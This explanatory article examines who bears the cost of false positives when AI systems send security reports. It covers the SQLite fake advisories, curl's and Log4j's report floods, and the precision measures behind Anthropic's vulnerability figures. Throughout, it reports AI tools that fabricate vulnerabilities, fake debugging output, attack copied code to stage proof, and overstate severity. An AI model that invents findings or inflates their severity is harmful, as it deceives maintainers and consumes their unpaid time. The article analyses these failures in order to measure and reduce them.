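# Who bears the cost of false positives from AI systems that report, accuse and act

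## What a false positive is and who can pay for it

A false positive is a case that a detection system wrongly flags as having some property, such as an honest payment marked as fraud or correct code given a security warning. Detection software has always produced false positives, but AI systems now act on their flags by writing to software maintainers, sending tips to the police, accusing authors and closing accounts, sometimes with no person in between. The person who has to find out that a flag is wrong often has no connection to the deployer, the organisation or person who runs the system and lets its output reach others.

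In July 2026 a new account on the code-hosting site GitHub published 55 security advisories, including one that reported a critical memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Researchers at the security company JFrog compiled the allegedly affected version from source in an isolated container, ran the sample attack and saw no crash. The function that supposedly contained the error did not yet exist in that version. They judged 54 of the 55 advisories to be complete fabrications (Berger 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*).

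JFrog pays its researchers for such work, but Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, relies on volunteers. They received 50 security reports between December 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 in the previous seventeen months. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, the maintainer ppkarwasz (2026) estimates that perhaps one in twenty described a real problem, even a minor one. The volunteers answered the rest with the same care.

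### Precision, recall and the base rate

Four measures describe any system that examines many items and flags some of them. The base rate is the share of examined items that are bad, such as fraudulent payments or exploitable bugs. Recall is the share of bad items that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad.

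A person who gets a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That probability is the system's precision, so the share of flags that are wrong is one minus precision. People often confuse this share with the false positive rate and read a 1% false positive rate as "one flag in a hundred is wrong", but the two numbers can be very different.

Suppose a system with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate examines 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are bad. It flags 90 of the bad items and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Of its 10,089 flags, 90 are right, so its precision is about 0.9% and a checker has to work through about 112 flags for each real case.

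The table shows what happens when one number changes and the rest stay as they were.

| | Bad items per 1,000,000 | Recall | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Perfect recall | 100 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| False positive rate cut a hundredfold | 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
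| Bad items a thousand times as common | 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

Perfect recall barely helps. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% helps a great deal, but more than half of the flags are still wrong. The software in the last row is the same as in the first, but nine flags in ten are right because what it looks for is more common. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), which is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too.

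This is why a buyer learns so little from "99% accurate" in an advertisement. If it means the share of all decisions that are correct, the starting system scores about 99%, with 989,991 items right out of a million, but a system that never flags anything scores 99.99%. If it means that the system is right about 99% of bad items and 99% of innocent ones, precision in this example is still just under 1%. A vendor that tested the same system on a sample in which half the items were bad could truthfully report that 99% of its flags were correct, but almost none would be correct for a buyer whose items are nearly all innocent.

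Low base rates and high false positive rates can also occur together. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes made-up findings as most common when someone explicitly asks an AI system to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. This is one maintainer's experience, but if the pattern is general, well-audited software draws the worst reports because it has so few vulnerabilities left to find.

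### The four parties who can pay

The deployer can bear the cost by checking flags before anyone else sees them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. The projects spent no time on the discarded findings. Figures from Contrast Security, which sells application security software and so has an interest in the comparison, give some idea of what such checking costs. The company scanned one of its own applications, 1.8 million lines long, for $315 in fees and got 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, quotes the company's $128,000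 figure in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

Contrast Security was both sender and checker, so the expense fell on the party that could decide whether to scan again. Had it sent the same 3,560 findings to somebody else's project, it would have spent only $315, and the rest would have fallen on the receiver, the person or body that gets a report and must decide whether it is true. In open source, the receiver often has nobody to share the work with. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports Stenberg's remark that the median project has a single maintainer. The maintainers' work doesn't appear in any accounts either, because it is done "in unpaid hours rather than in invoices", as *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) puts it.

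A false positive can also harm the flagged person, whom a flag accuses or whose account, money or work it affects. The developers of SQLite were in this position in July, when nobody sent them the advisories and false entries went into CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, through MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that helps to run it. According to SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), in *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, MITRE did not try to contact the developers. Hipp complained that MITRE accepts entries without validation but demands validation before it will remove one. The entries came down within a week or so, after other organisations objected. A person whose bank freezes an account on a false fraud flag has the same problem with higher stakes, because the loss starts at once and the person has to prove that nothing happened.

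False positives also harm people with real cases, who wait behind the false ones and are easy to overlook because they never hear about the flag. Public work on Log4j slowed while the volunteers dealt with security reports. Their spokesman in that discussion, ppkarwasz, planned to spend at most 20% of his Log4j time on such reports and to sort them quickly into serious and questionable. The questionable ones, including any genuine reports mistaken for them, might wait weeks or months. Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, tried requiring a minimum reputation score from anyone reporting through its bug-reporting platform. Marco Ippolito, who helps the project sort its reports, points out in HeroDevs' *The AI Security Slop Problem* (2026) that this rule can block a skilled researcher with a new account, who may then give up and leave the vulnerability unfixed.

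False positives can lead to missed cases. A detector may have excellent measured recall, but its findings help the software's users only if they also get past a tired human reviewer. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a maintainer who gets 20 to 40 reports a week admits to having accepted too many bad ones in the past and now prefers to push back too hard. That is a sensible response to low precision, but it will probably mean rejecting some true reports.

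### What a mistake does depends on the act

Which of these people pays depends largely on what the deployer lets a flag do.

A flag may only alert the deployer's own staff. A mistake then wastes some of an employee's time, and the employee can complain to whoever maintains the system. The deployer bears that loss and learns of the error, so it has both a reason to improve the system and the information to do so.

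That link weakens when the flag is sent to an outsider as a report. The receiver does the checking, and the deployer may never learn the result. Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes how the maintainer of the colour-management library tested this by planting a comment in the code that hinted at a possible overflow where none could occur. Within days, reports of a "high importance vulnerability" arrived without analysis or steps to reproduce the fault. Most senders did not answer the emails telling them they were wrong, so their next reports seem unlikely to be any better.

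An accusation is a claim, made to other people, that a particular person or their work is at fault. The harm begins when those people hear it, which may be well before anyone checks it, and any correction then has to reach them too. The software company Red Hat at first gave one of the invented SQLite flaws a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. A day later it had lowered the score to 7.6, which still counts as "high", although the bug did not exist.

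When a system applies sanctions without review, it closes the account or blocks the payment itself. A mistake takes effect immediately, and no one looks at it unless the flagged person objects. People who don't know how to object, or can't afford to, stay sanctioned. In the deployer's records, they look the same as people who were flagged correctly and didn't object, which makes the system harder to measure.

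A precision of 47% might be good enough for an internal alert, where it means checking about two flags to find one real case. For a sanction, it would mean punishing more innocent people than guilty ones. A deployer therefore needs a precision threshold, the lowest precision it will accept, for each kind of act. It also has to allow for one kind of flag turning into another as it is passed on. The SQLite advisories began as one account's reports and ended up in official databases that companies' scanners read automatically. Berger warns that an AI agent set to repair known flaws might look for the non-existent function and alter working code. Whoever posted the advisories had no power to sanction anyone, but a long enough chain of automated systems relying on them might have led to a sanction.

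### Why the cost moves to other people

Writing a convincing security report used to take skill and time, which kept the number of bad ones down. AI has weakened this rough filter without making reports correspondingly easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) makes this argument about scientific papers, and it applies directly to security reports. Ippolito estimates that a report takes thirty seconds to generate and an hour to review. These are a practitioner's round numbers, but they would have to be off by a factor of about a hundred for generating a report to take as long as reviewing it.

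It has meanwhile become harder to judge whether a report is true from how polished it is. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and compared those written with AI involvement to others from the same project and quarter. The AI-involved reports were more complete, and the share rated high in quality was 8.7 percentage points larger. But among reports on which maintainers had reached a verdict, the AI-involved ones were no more likely to be valid. Supporting evidence also needs checking, since maintainers rejected about 24% of AI-generated reproducers (code meant to trigger the bug) and about 5% of others.

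Checking has become somewhat easier. The Linux company SUSE ran many of the fake SQLite entries through Anthropic's model Claude, which identified them as fabricated, and the maintainer at Adventures in Nodeland now sorts reports with an AI agent, though only by repeatedly challenging its conclusions. But The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* reports Berger's view that verifying a claim takes as much work as it always did, because someone must read the source, build the right version and run the attack. Ma adds that each new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat the check, whereas the author has to write the report only once.

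Better models will not necessarily reduce the work of assessing reports. Liu and colleagues found that, among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the share judged valid rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter, but the share of AI-involved reports still without a verdict also grew, to 52% in 2026. By October 2026, Stenberg described the reports to curl as high in quality and volume, and said each took hours to days to assess. Fewer false positives per hundred reports is progress, but if the number of reports grows fast enough, receivers may lose as many hours to false ones as before.

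*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) helps explain why senders don't check first. It models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how hard to check the result. The worker benefits from checking only when the AI has made a mistake, the check catches it, and the gain from correcting it outweighs the extra effort. Some workers will therefore rationally check less than their employer would like. Unlike the worker, a stranger who sends a report and never hears of it again loses nothing if it is wrong, so the only reason left to check is the hope of a reward for being right. If doing the job properly takes more effort than the reward is worth, the model predicts that the stranger won't check at all.

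Economists call a cost like this an externality because it falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it, and the price of the activity does not include their losses. The textbook example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Because the neighbours pay the laundry bill, the factory makes too much smoke, even if its owner bears them no ill will. Ma's phrase for unreliable papers piling up in the scientific record, "epistemic pollution", is based on the same idea.

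Unlike smoke, which harms everyone it reaches, a correct security report from a stranger can protect every user of a program. The finder captures little of that value, so economists would expect too few good reports as well as too many bad ones. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for confirmed vulnerabilities, exist to correct the shortage. But because they charge nothing for false reports, they also make it worthwhile to send many guesses that took little effort. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026, after its confirmed rate, the share of reports that the receiver accepts as what the sender claimed, had fallen below 5%.

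## Deciding what counts as a correct report and measuring it

A confirmed rate depends on what the receiver is confirming. In late October 2026 a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source code and sends its findings without human review. On 5 November an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium severity and the other 44 low. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last one was completely wrong, and following its advice would have replaced correct code with a version containing the flaw it warned about.

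A bug is any fault in a program, while a vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic sent the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, and 5 of them were, which is a precision of 11%. If every finding that pointed to a real problem counts, precision is 41 in 45, or 91%. If a finding must be a vulnerability and have the right severity, precision is 4 in 45, or 9%, because the maintainers lowered the one medium rating to low.

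A list that is 91% right is useful to someone with time to fix bugs. But a security team has to treat each claimed vulnerability as possibly urgent until it has assessed it, and curl's maintainers had to assess 45 claims to find five vulnerabilities. Stenberg added the reports to the project's tracker over several days to reduce the impact on the team. He concludes that they were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities", and writes that curl may reconsider taking part if later batches are as trivial.

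curl had also raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the maintainers might have confirmed some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. The published counts don't show how much of that gap comes from Claude and how much from the stricter standard.

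A smaller batch in May had produced similar results. Anthropic had recently started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. Someone with access scanned curl and passed on a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity (Stenberg, 2026). Three of the others were false positives about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. According to the report's note on method, the model had re-read the source code for every finding before recording it, so "confirmed" meant only that the model had checked its own work. But the report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, and almost none of those were false. In both batches, Claude was good at finding faults but much worse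 at judging which of them counted as security problems under curl's rules.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry read the May result differently, as a reflection of curl's robust security more than of the model's limits. Both readings can be true, because years of searching have left few vulnerabilities in curl, which makes the base rate low. In a less thoroughly tested project, more than 11% of such a batch would probably be confirmed.

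### What Anthropic's 94.2% counts

Anthropic's figure for its own findings is far higher. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities found by Claude models up to 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid, a precision of 94.2%, which Anthropic calls the "true positive rate".

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines true positives broadly, including duplicates and "won't fix" findings. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, for example because it involves an attack the project doesn't commit to defending against, or because it is in code that normally never runs. Firms engaged by Anthropic judge the findings before the maintainer sees the report. Anthropic says it relies on these firms because it learns a maintainer's view only after reporting. It adds that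 the firms can make mistakes, and that the number of patches is a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

By this definition, many of curl's 36 "just bugs" would probably count as valid. Anthropic's 94.2% is therefore more comparable to curl's 91% than to its 11%, and it doesn't contradict curl's figures. But a maintainer who takes "94.2% true positives" to mean 94 vulnerabilities per hundred reports will be disappointed.

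The figure also doesn't describe the reports maintainers receive. The firms report only the findings they confirm, so the 5.8% they reject aren't sent to maintainers. By 2 November maintainers had received 1,862 reports this way, and their precision should be close to 100% by the firms' own standard. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly, without the same independent check, labelled "May contain false positives". These made up 63% of all reports sent, and the dashboard has no precision figure for them.

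The findings sent directly also differ in severity from those that outside firms review, since Anthropic prioritizes high and critical findings for review. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings in total at that time. So about nine in ten reviewed findings were rated high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates and 16% of the 1,129 reports that Anthropic had by then sent unreviewed. Curl's November batch contained no high or critical findings.

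Anthropic sends unreviewed findings because maintainers asked for some of them and human review is slow. When it announced OSS Scanner in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it had reviewed about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates. Projects have to apply to join, and *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for those that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical severity. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings, and to generally accepting the maintainer's view when they disagree on severity. curl had asked for the scan, and Stenberg points out that somebody else would probably have found and reported the same faults anyway. curl was in a much better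 position than the Log4j volunteers, who had agreed to nothing.

### Checking VulnCheck's criticism

The most persistent outside critic of these figures is VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so competes for the attention of the same security teams. Its researcher Patrick Garrity works from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings. Anthropic first publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from its details, and reveals the details later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the details haven't changed.

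In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity counts 419 withdrawn entries, about 1,650 duplicates and only 217 fixes among 7,349 entries, and asks how the true positive rate can meanwhile have risen from 90.8% to 94.2%. The withdrawals are weak evidence against that increase, because Anthropic withdraws an entry not only when it retracts the finding but also when the bug was already known or when an edit to the details produces a new hash. Even if all 419 were false positives, they would make up 5.7% of the ledger, about the share that the outside firms reject. However, the withdrawals leave out any false positives that nobody has noticed.

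Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings, so Garrity is mistaken in taking the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the bugs first while Anthropic holds them back. But Anthropic says it had counted many of these duplicates as reported to maintainers, and that removing them lowered its totals in November. The total for direct reports fell, so unreviewed reports seem to have contained many duplicates, and some maintainers may have had to assess the same bug twice.

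The number of patched findings is also a poor measure of precision, because it depends on how much time maintainers have as well as on whether the reports were right. The dashboard has 629 patched findings, almost three times the ledger's 217. The share of findings that outside firms judged valid has risen. They had accepted 1,726 of 1,900 by May, and subtracting those from the November totals shows that they accepted 4,283 of 4,476, or 95.7%, between May and November. The arithmetic is not suspicious, since Claude may have become more accurate or the firms may have received easier cases.

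VulnCheck has a much better case on severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers mostly give a rating when they publish a security advisory, so the comparison leaves out findings they dismissed. Including those might well widen the gap.

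Anthropic's comparison of Claude's ratings with those of outside firms, rather than maintainers, appears more favorable to Claude. The ratings matched exactly in 88% of 1,868 findings. Claude's rating was higher in 169 of the 225 cases where they differed, and the firms upheld only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. Still, the firms rated 96% of the findings that Claude had called high or critical as one or the other. The corresponding share in May was 62.4%, with invalid findings counted in the total.

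Claude may have got better at rating severity since May, or the apparent improvement may come from which findings were compared. The November comparison covers findings that are both on the ledger and reviewed by a firm, and their number is close to the 1,862 that had gone to maintainers after review. Anthropic reports the most severe findings first, so those that the firms downgraded are probably still in the queue and missing from the comparison.

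Anthropic attributes disagreement with maintainers to project-specific severity rules that Claude can't see when it makes its assessment. That fits what happened at curl, and it suggests that the sender could reduce disagreement by looking up a project's rules and giving them to the model before it rates anything. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) makes the related complaint that the ledger gives ratings without the metrics behind them, such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, so an outsider can see that two ratings differ but can't work out why.

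Bruce Schneier, a security expert with no competing product, complained in June that Anthropic was in effect asking people to trust it. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls the withholding of details "a big problem". Anthropic argues that details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep the findings secret for a while. But this does not justify withholding a count of how maintainers judged the reports sent to them directly, since that count would be of no use to an attacker.

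### Measuring precision from a sample

A deployer can measure the precision of what it sends with ordinary sampling, and most of the effort goes into avoiding a flattering sample.

An evaluation should state the claim it is testing before anyone sees a result. For a vulnerability report, this might be "a vulnerability under the receiving project's current security policy, at the stated severity or higher". Much of the published evidence is vague on this point or measures something else. Anthropic cites Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, with a false positive rate that Cloudflare's team considers better than human testers'. "False positive rate" here probably means one minus precision, but the citation includes no number or definition. Anthropic also cites CyberGym, an academic benchmark that measures recall, not precision.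 Models went from finding under 20% of its vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

The next step is to draw a random sample from the reports that go out. The easiest mistake is to review only the best candidates, often unintentionally, because it makes sense to check the most serious findings first. Anthropic's May figures show how much this can affect measured precision. Claude had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical, and 90.6% of those that reviewers assessed were valid. If only half of the other 16,817 candidates were valid, precision over the whole set would be 61%, even though every figure in the review was accurate.

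There is some evidence that the lower-rated findings were better than that. Subtracting one May count from the other leaves about 150 reviewed findings with lower ratings, of which about 139, or 94%, were valid. But the two counts don't cover exactly the same reviews, and nobody has explained how those 150 were chosen. A deployer can check severe findings more often and still get an unbiased overall figure if it samples at random within each severity level and weights each level by its share of the reports sent.

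The receiver is the natural choice to judge the sample, because the receiver's definition determines what happens to a report. But receivers get tired and change their standards, which biases their verdicts. Making the verdicts public helps. Since 26 October 2026, Stenberg and the curl team have asked people to file reports of low and medium severity as public issues, where outsiders can read the reasoning and object to it. The alternative is a blind reviewer, who doesn't know which system produced a report or how confident that system was. It helps to mix in some reports written by people and a few that the organiser knows to be false, since a reviewer who accepts the false ones isn't checking properly.

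Many reports never get a verdict, and a missing verdict is not a confirmation. Anthropic's dashboard lists 3,635 findings as "acknowledged by maintainer", which means only that the maintainer replied. The safe method is to calculate precision twice, counting the undecided reports first as correct and then as incorrect, and publish both results. On 9 November VulnCheck counted 34 of the curl reports as public, with six confirmed, 19 rejected and nine undecided. If the verdicts held, precision among those 34 had to lie between 18% (6 of 34) and 44% (15 of 34). Dropping the undecided reports would have given 24%. The final result for the whole batch was 11%, below even the lower bound, because the other reports did worse and the maintainers ended up with five confirmations, not six. The first verdicts to arrive are also not a random sample. Successful appeals have the same problem as a measure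 of error, because they leave out everyone who never appealed.

Duplicates and reports that overstate severity should each be counted separately. A duplicate can be true and still waste the receiver's time, and a deployer that counts it as correct has no reason to check for duplicates before sending. Garrity found 18 ledger entries that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These findings were presumably correct when Claude made them, and the problem was the delay in reporting them. Overstating severity moves a report ahead of more serious ones in the queue. A single combined score would not show the deployer which of these problems to fix.

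### How much a small sample can prove

With 45 reports, chance matters a good deal. The Wilson interval is a standard way to allow for it that works reasonably well with small samples. If *p* is the observed share of correct reports, *n* the number judged and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 5 correct reports out of 45 this gives roughly 5% to 24%. The table applies the same formula to the other results.

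| Findings and standard | Judge | Correct | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl, May, as vulnerabilities | curl security team | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4% to 62% |
| curl, November, as vulnerabilities | curl maintainers | 5 of 45 | 11% | 5% to 24% |
| curl, November, as problems of any kind | curl maintainers | 41 of 45 | 91% | 79% to 96% |
| Anthropic's reviewed findings, by its definition | Outside firms | 6,009 of 6,376 | 94.2% | 93.6% to 94.8% |

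The first two intervals overlap too much to conclude that Claude did worse on curl in November than in May. The next two also overlap, which supports the suspicion that they measure nearly the same thing.

An interval covers only some of the ways a figure can be wrong. The curl maintainers judged all 45 reports, so 11% is exact for that batch, and the interval estimates how the same system would do on further, similar findings in curl. The interval also assumes that errors are independent. One misunderstanding of curl's rules might produce ten wrong reports, and then the real uncertainty would be larger than the formula suggests. The last row has a very narrow interval because the sample is large, but no formula can correct for how Anthropic chose which findings to review.

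Measuring a precision of around 90% to within three percentage points takes about 385 judged reports. At an hour each, that is nearly ten weeks of full-time work, and curl's reports often take longer. A deployer that sends a few dozen reports a year can't do this and should publish the wide interval instead. One that sends thousands can pay for the checking, and if it doesn't, the people who receive its reports will do the same work anyway, but no one will collect the results.

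Measurements also go out of date. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security scanner showed an empty list. By the next day AISLE, a company with a competing tool, had sent 29 reports. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) credits the company with six new entries in the public vulnerability catalogue. Ten weeks after the empty result, Anthropic's scanner produced its 45 findings. Either the model, its instructions or how sure it had to be before reporting had changed, and Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model the scanner uses.

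A deployer should measure the accuracy of its reports again whenever it changes the model or its instructions, or starts sending reports to a new kind of receiver. Anthropic's dashboard combines Mythos Preview and other Claude models in one running total, so thousands of older verdicts would dilute any decline in the newest model's accuracy. Separate figures for each model and quarter would show such a decline much sooner.

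## Counting the work left to the people who receive reports

A deployer that knows the precision of its reports can estimate how much work they make for other people. If checking a report takes *h* hours on average and a share *p* of the reports is correct, the receiver spends *h*/*p* hours for each real finding. At 5% precision, the receiver checks about nineteen false reports for every correct one.

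Christopher Robinson, technology chief of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, gives a rough value for *h* in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. He says reports become a burden if each takes a maintainer two to eight unbudgeted hours. The figure comes from a remark, not a measurement.

| Precision | Reports per real finding | Hours per real finding, at 2 hours each | At 8 hours each |
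|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 30 | 60 | 240 |
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 13 | 53 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 16 |

Improving precision saves the most time when precision is low. Going from 5% to 15% saves 27 to 107 hours per real finding, while going from 50% to 60% saves less than three hours.

The curl team's figures are similar. Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. That makes 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 per real vulnerability, since about 5% of reports were being confirmed at the time. Stenberg works on curl full time, but a colleague may have only three hours a week for it, and one long report can use up all three. The team had received eight reports in the week before he wrote.

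The average time per report hides the difference between real and false reports. A maintainer can often dismiss a false one quickly, while a real one needs a fix, a search for the version that introduced the fault and a public advisory. If a real report takes *t* hours and a false one *f* hours, then at precision *p* the work per real finding is *t* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p* hours. False positives add only the second term, because somebody would have to do the rest anyway. With made-up values of ten hours for *t* and one hour for *f*, the second term is 19 hours at 5% precision and just under 6 hours at 15%.

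Some false reports take much longer than an hour to check because they come with false evidence. In May 2025 curl received a report of an attack on its support for HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that web browsers use, complete with output from a debugging tool. The function named in the report did not exist and the output was fake. Stenberg admitted he wasted far too much time on it, Brockmeier reports. According to the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, AI models also often copy part of a program's code into a test file and attack the copy. The sample attack then works but proves nothing about the program itself, and a maintainer has to read it closely to notice.

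Rejecting a report doesn't always end the work either. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes a bug in how curl matched website certificates. It mattered only for host names that the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The curl team fixed it in December 2025 but declined to call it a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026 and got nearly the same answer each time. MITRE agreed with curl on 24 June.

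### curl from 2019 to 2026

curl launched its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for many organisations. Rewards ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards by the time it closed at the end of January 2026. For years more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. There weren't many of them, since Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, puts the total at almost 600 in just over six years, or fewer than two a week.

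The confirmed rate began to fall in the second half of 2024. In 2025 it dropped below 5%, while reports came in at more than twice the earlier rate. By July about 20% of submissions were recognisable AI fabrications, so roughly three quarters were neither real vulnerabilities nor obviously the work of an AI. Stenberg suspects that AI had misled many of those senders too. In one December week curl received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none of them. In his weekly email of 20 December 2025, Stenberg complained that he had done almost nothing except handle reports. At Robinson's rate, those twelve would have taken between 24 and 96 hours.

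curl was not typical in 2025. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that paid bounties, and reports to Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg thinks money was a large part of the explanation, but those projects offered money too, so something else about curl, perhaps its fame, probably attracted the extra senders.

After a month of taking reports through GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026 without rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of reports confirmed that April at 15–16%, back to about the 2024 level, with twice as many reports as in 2025. In an informal poll, more than twenty other projects told him that they saw the same trend, so better AI models probably explain more of the recovery than the end of curl's bounty does. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the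 2024 rate.

Combining these rates with Robinson's two to eight hours gives a rough picture of the workload.

| | Reports a week | Confirmed rate | Hours of checking a week | Hours per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 1.6 | 15% | 3 to 13 | 13 to 53 |
| 2025 | about 3.5 | 5% | 7 to 28 | 40 to 160 |
| Spring 2026 | about 7 | 15% | 14 to 56 | 13 to 53 |

By spring 2026, curl had fully recovered as measured by hours per confirmed vulnerability, but its weekly workload was twice that of 2025, the year that led it to end the bounty. The table probably understates the increase, because it assumes that every report takes the same time. According to Stenberg's October slides, higher-quality reports take longer to assess. Stenberg (2026) also complains in *ignore the slop* that every report now runs to hundreds of lines, often with repetitive explanations.

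Higher precision can increase the total work. If, for illustration, a real report takes ten hours and a false one takes one hour, ten reports take an average of 14.5 hours at 5% precision and 23.5 hours at 15%. The extra time is much better spent, because it goes into fixing real flaws, but the same few people have to do the work.

In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg writes that he spends almost every day on the queue and is working more than ever before, and that his wife has raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In his weekly email of 5 June 2026, he apologised to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes.

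In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, writes that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to features and documentation they had neglected. Some of that was probably due to the summer holiday. The team feared that many saved-up reports would arrive in August, but only seven came in the first week, and one of them was real (Stenberg, email, 8 August 2026). It is unclear what happened to the missing July reports. Some finders may have given up or lost interest, which would be a loss if their findings were real.

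Later, during one stretch in October, about ten reports arrived each day, and Stenberg's email of 24 October 2026 describes most of a week spent sorting them. Even at two hours each, ten reports take 20 hours to check, which would fill the working day of at least two people. In response, the team moved minor reports into the open from 26 October. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that the work per report stays the same, but hopes that more people will share it. However, attackers can now read about minor flaws for longer before users get the fix.

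The first results are encouraging. Stenberg wrote in an email of 21 November 2026 that newcomers are finding work to do among the public issues and sending in fixes, and that curl had already merged code from over 200 people that year, a record. He now spends more of his time reviewing what they send. That week the team received eight reports and confirmed none, which can happen even if quality hasn't collapsed. If 15% of reports are real, a batch of eight will contain no real ones about 27% of the time.

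curl is meanwhile fixing far more vulnerabilities than it used to. It published ten with its September release and 24 in October, and Stenberg's email of 5 December 2026 lists 19 more for a release on 9 December. Those three releases make 53, against 87 confirmed in almost seven years of the bounty.

### Correct reports that repeat each other

On the Linux kernel's private security mailing list, most reports are now correct, but the maintainers still can't keep up. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, says the list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by spring 2026. If each takes two hours to check, that is 70 to 140 hours of work a week. The kernel team had to bring in more maintainers.

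Many of the correct reports are duplicates, because researchers run similar AI tools on the same code. People outside a private list can't see earlier reports, so even a careful sender can't avoid repeating a known bug. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, called the Linux list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that were already weeks old.

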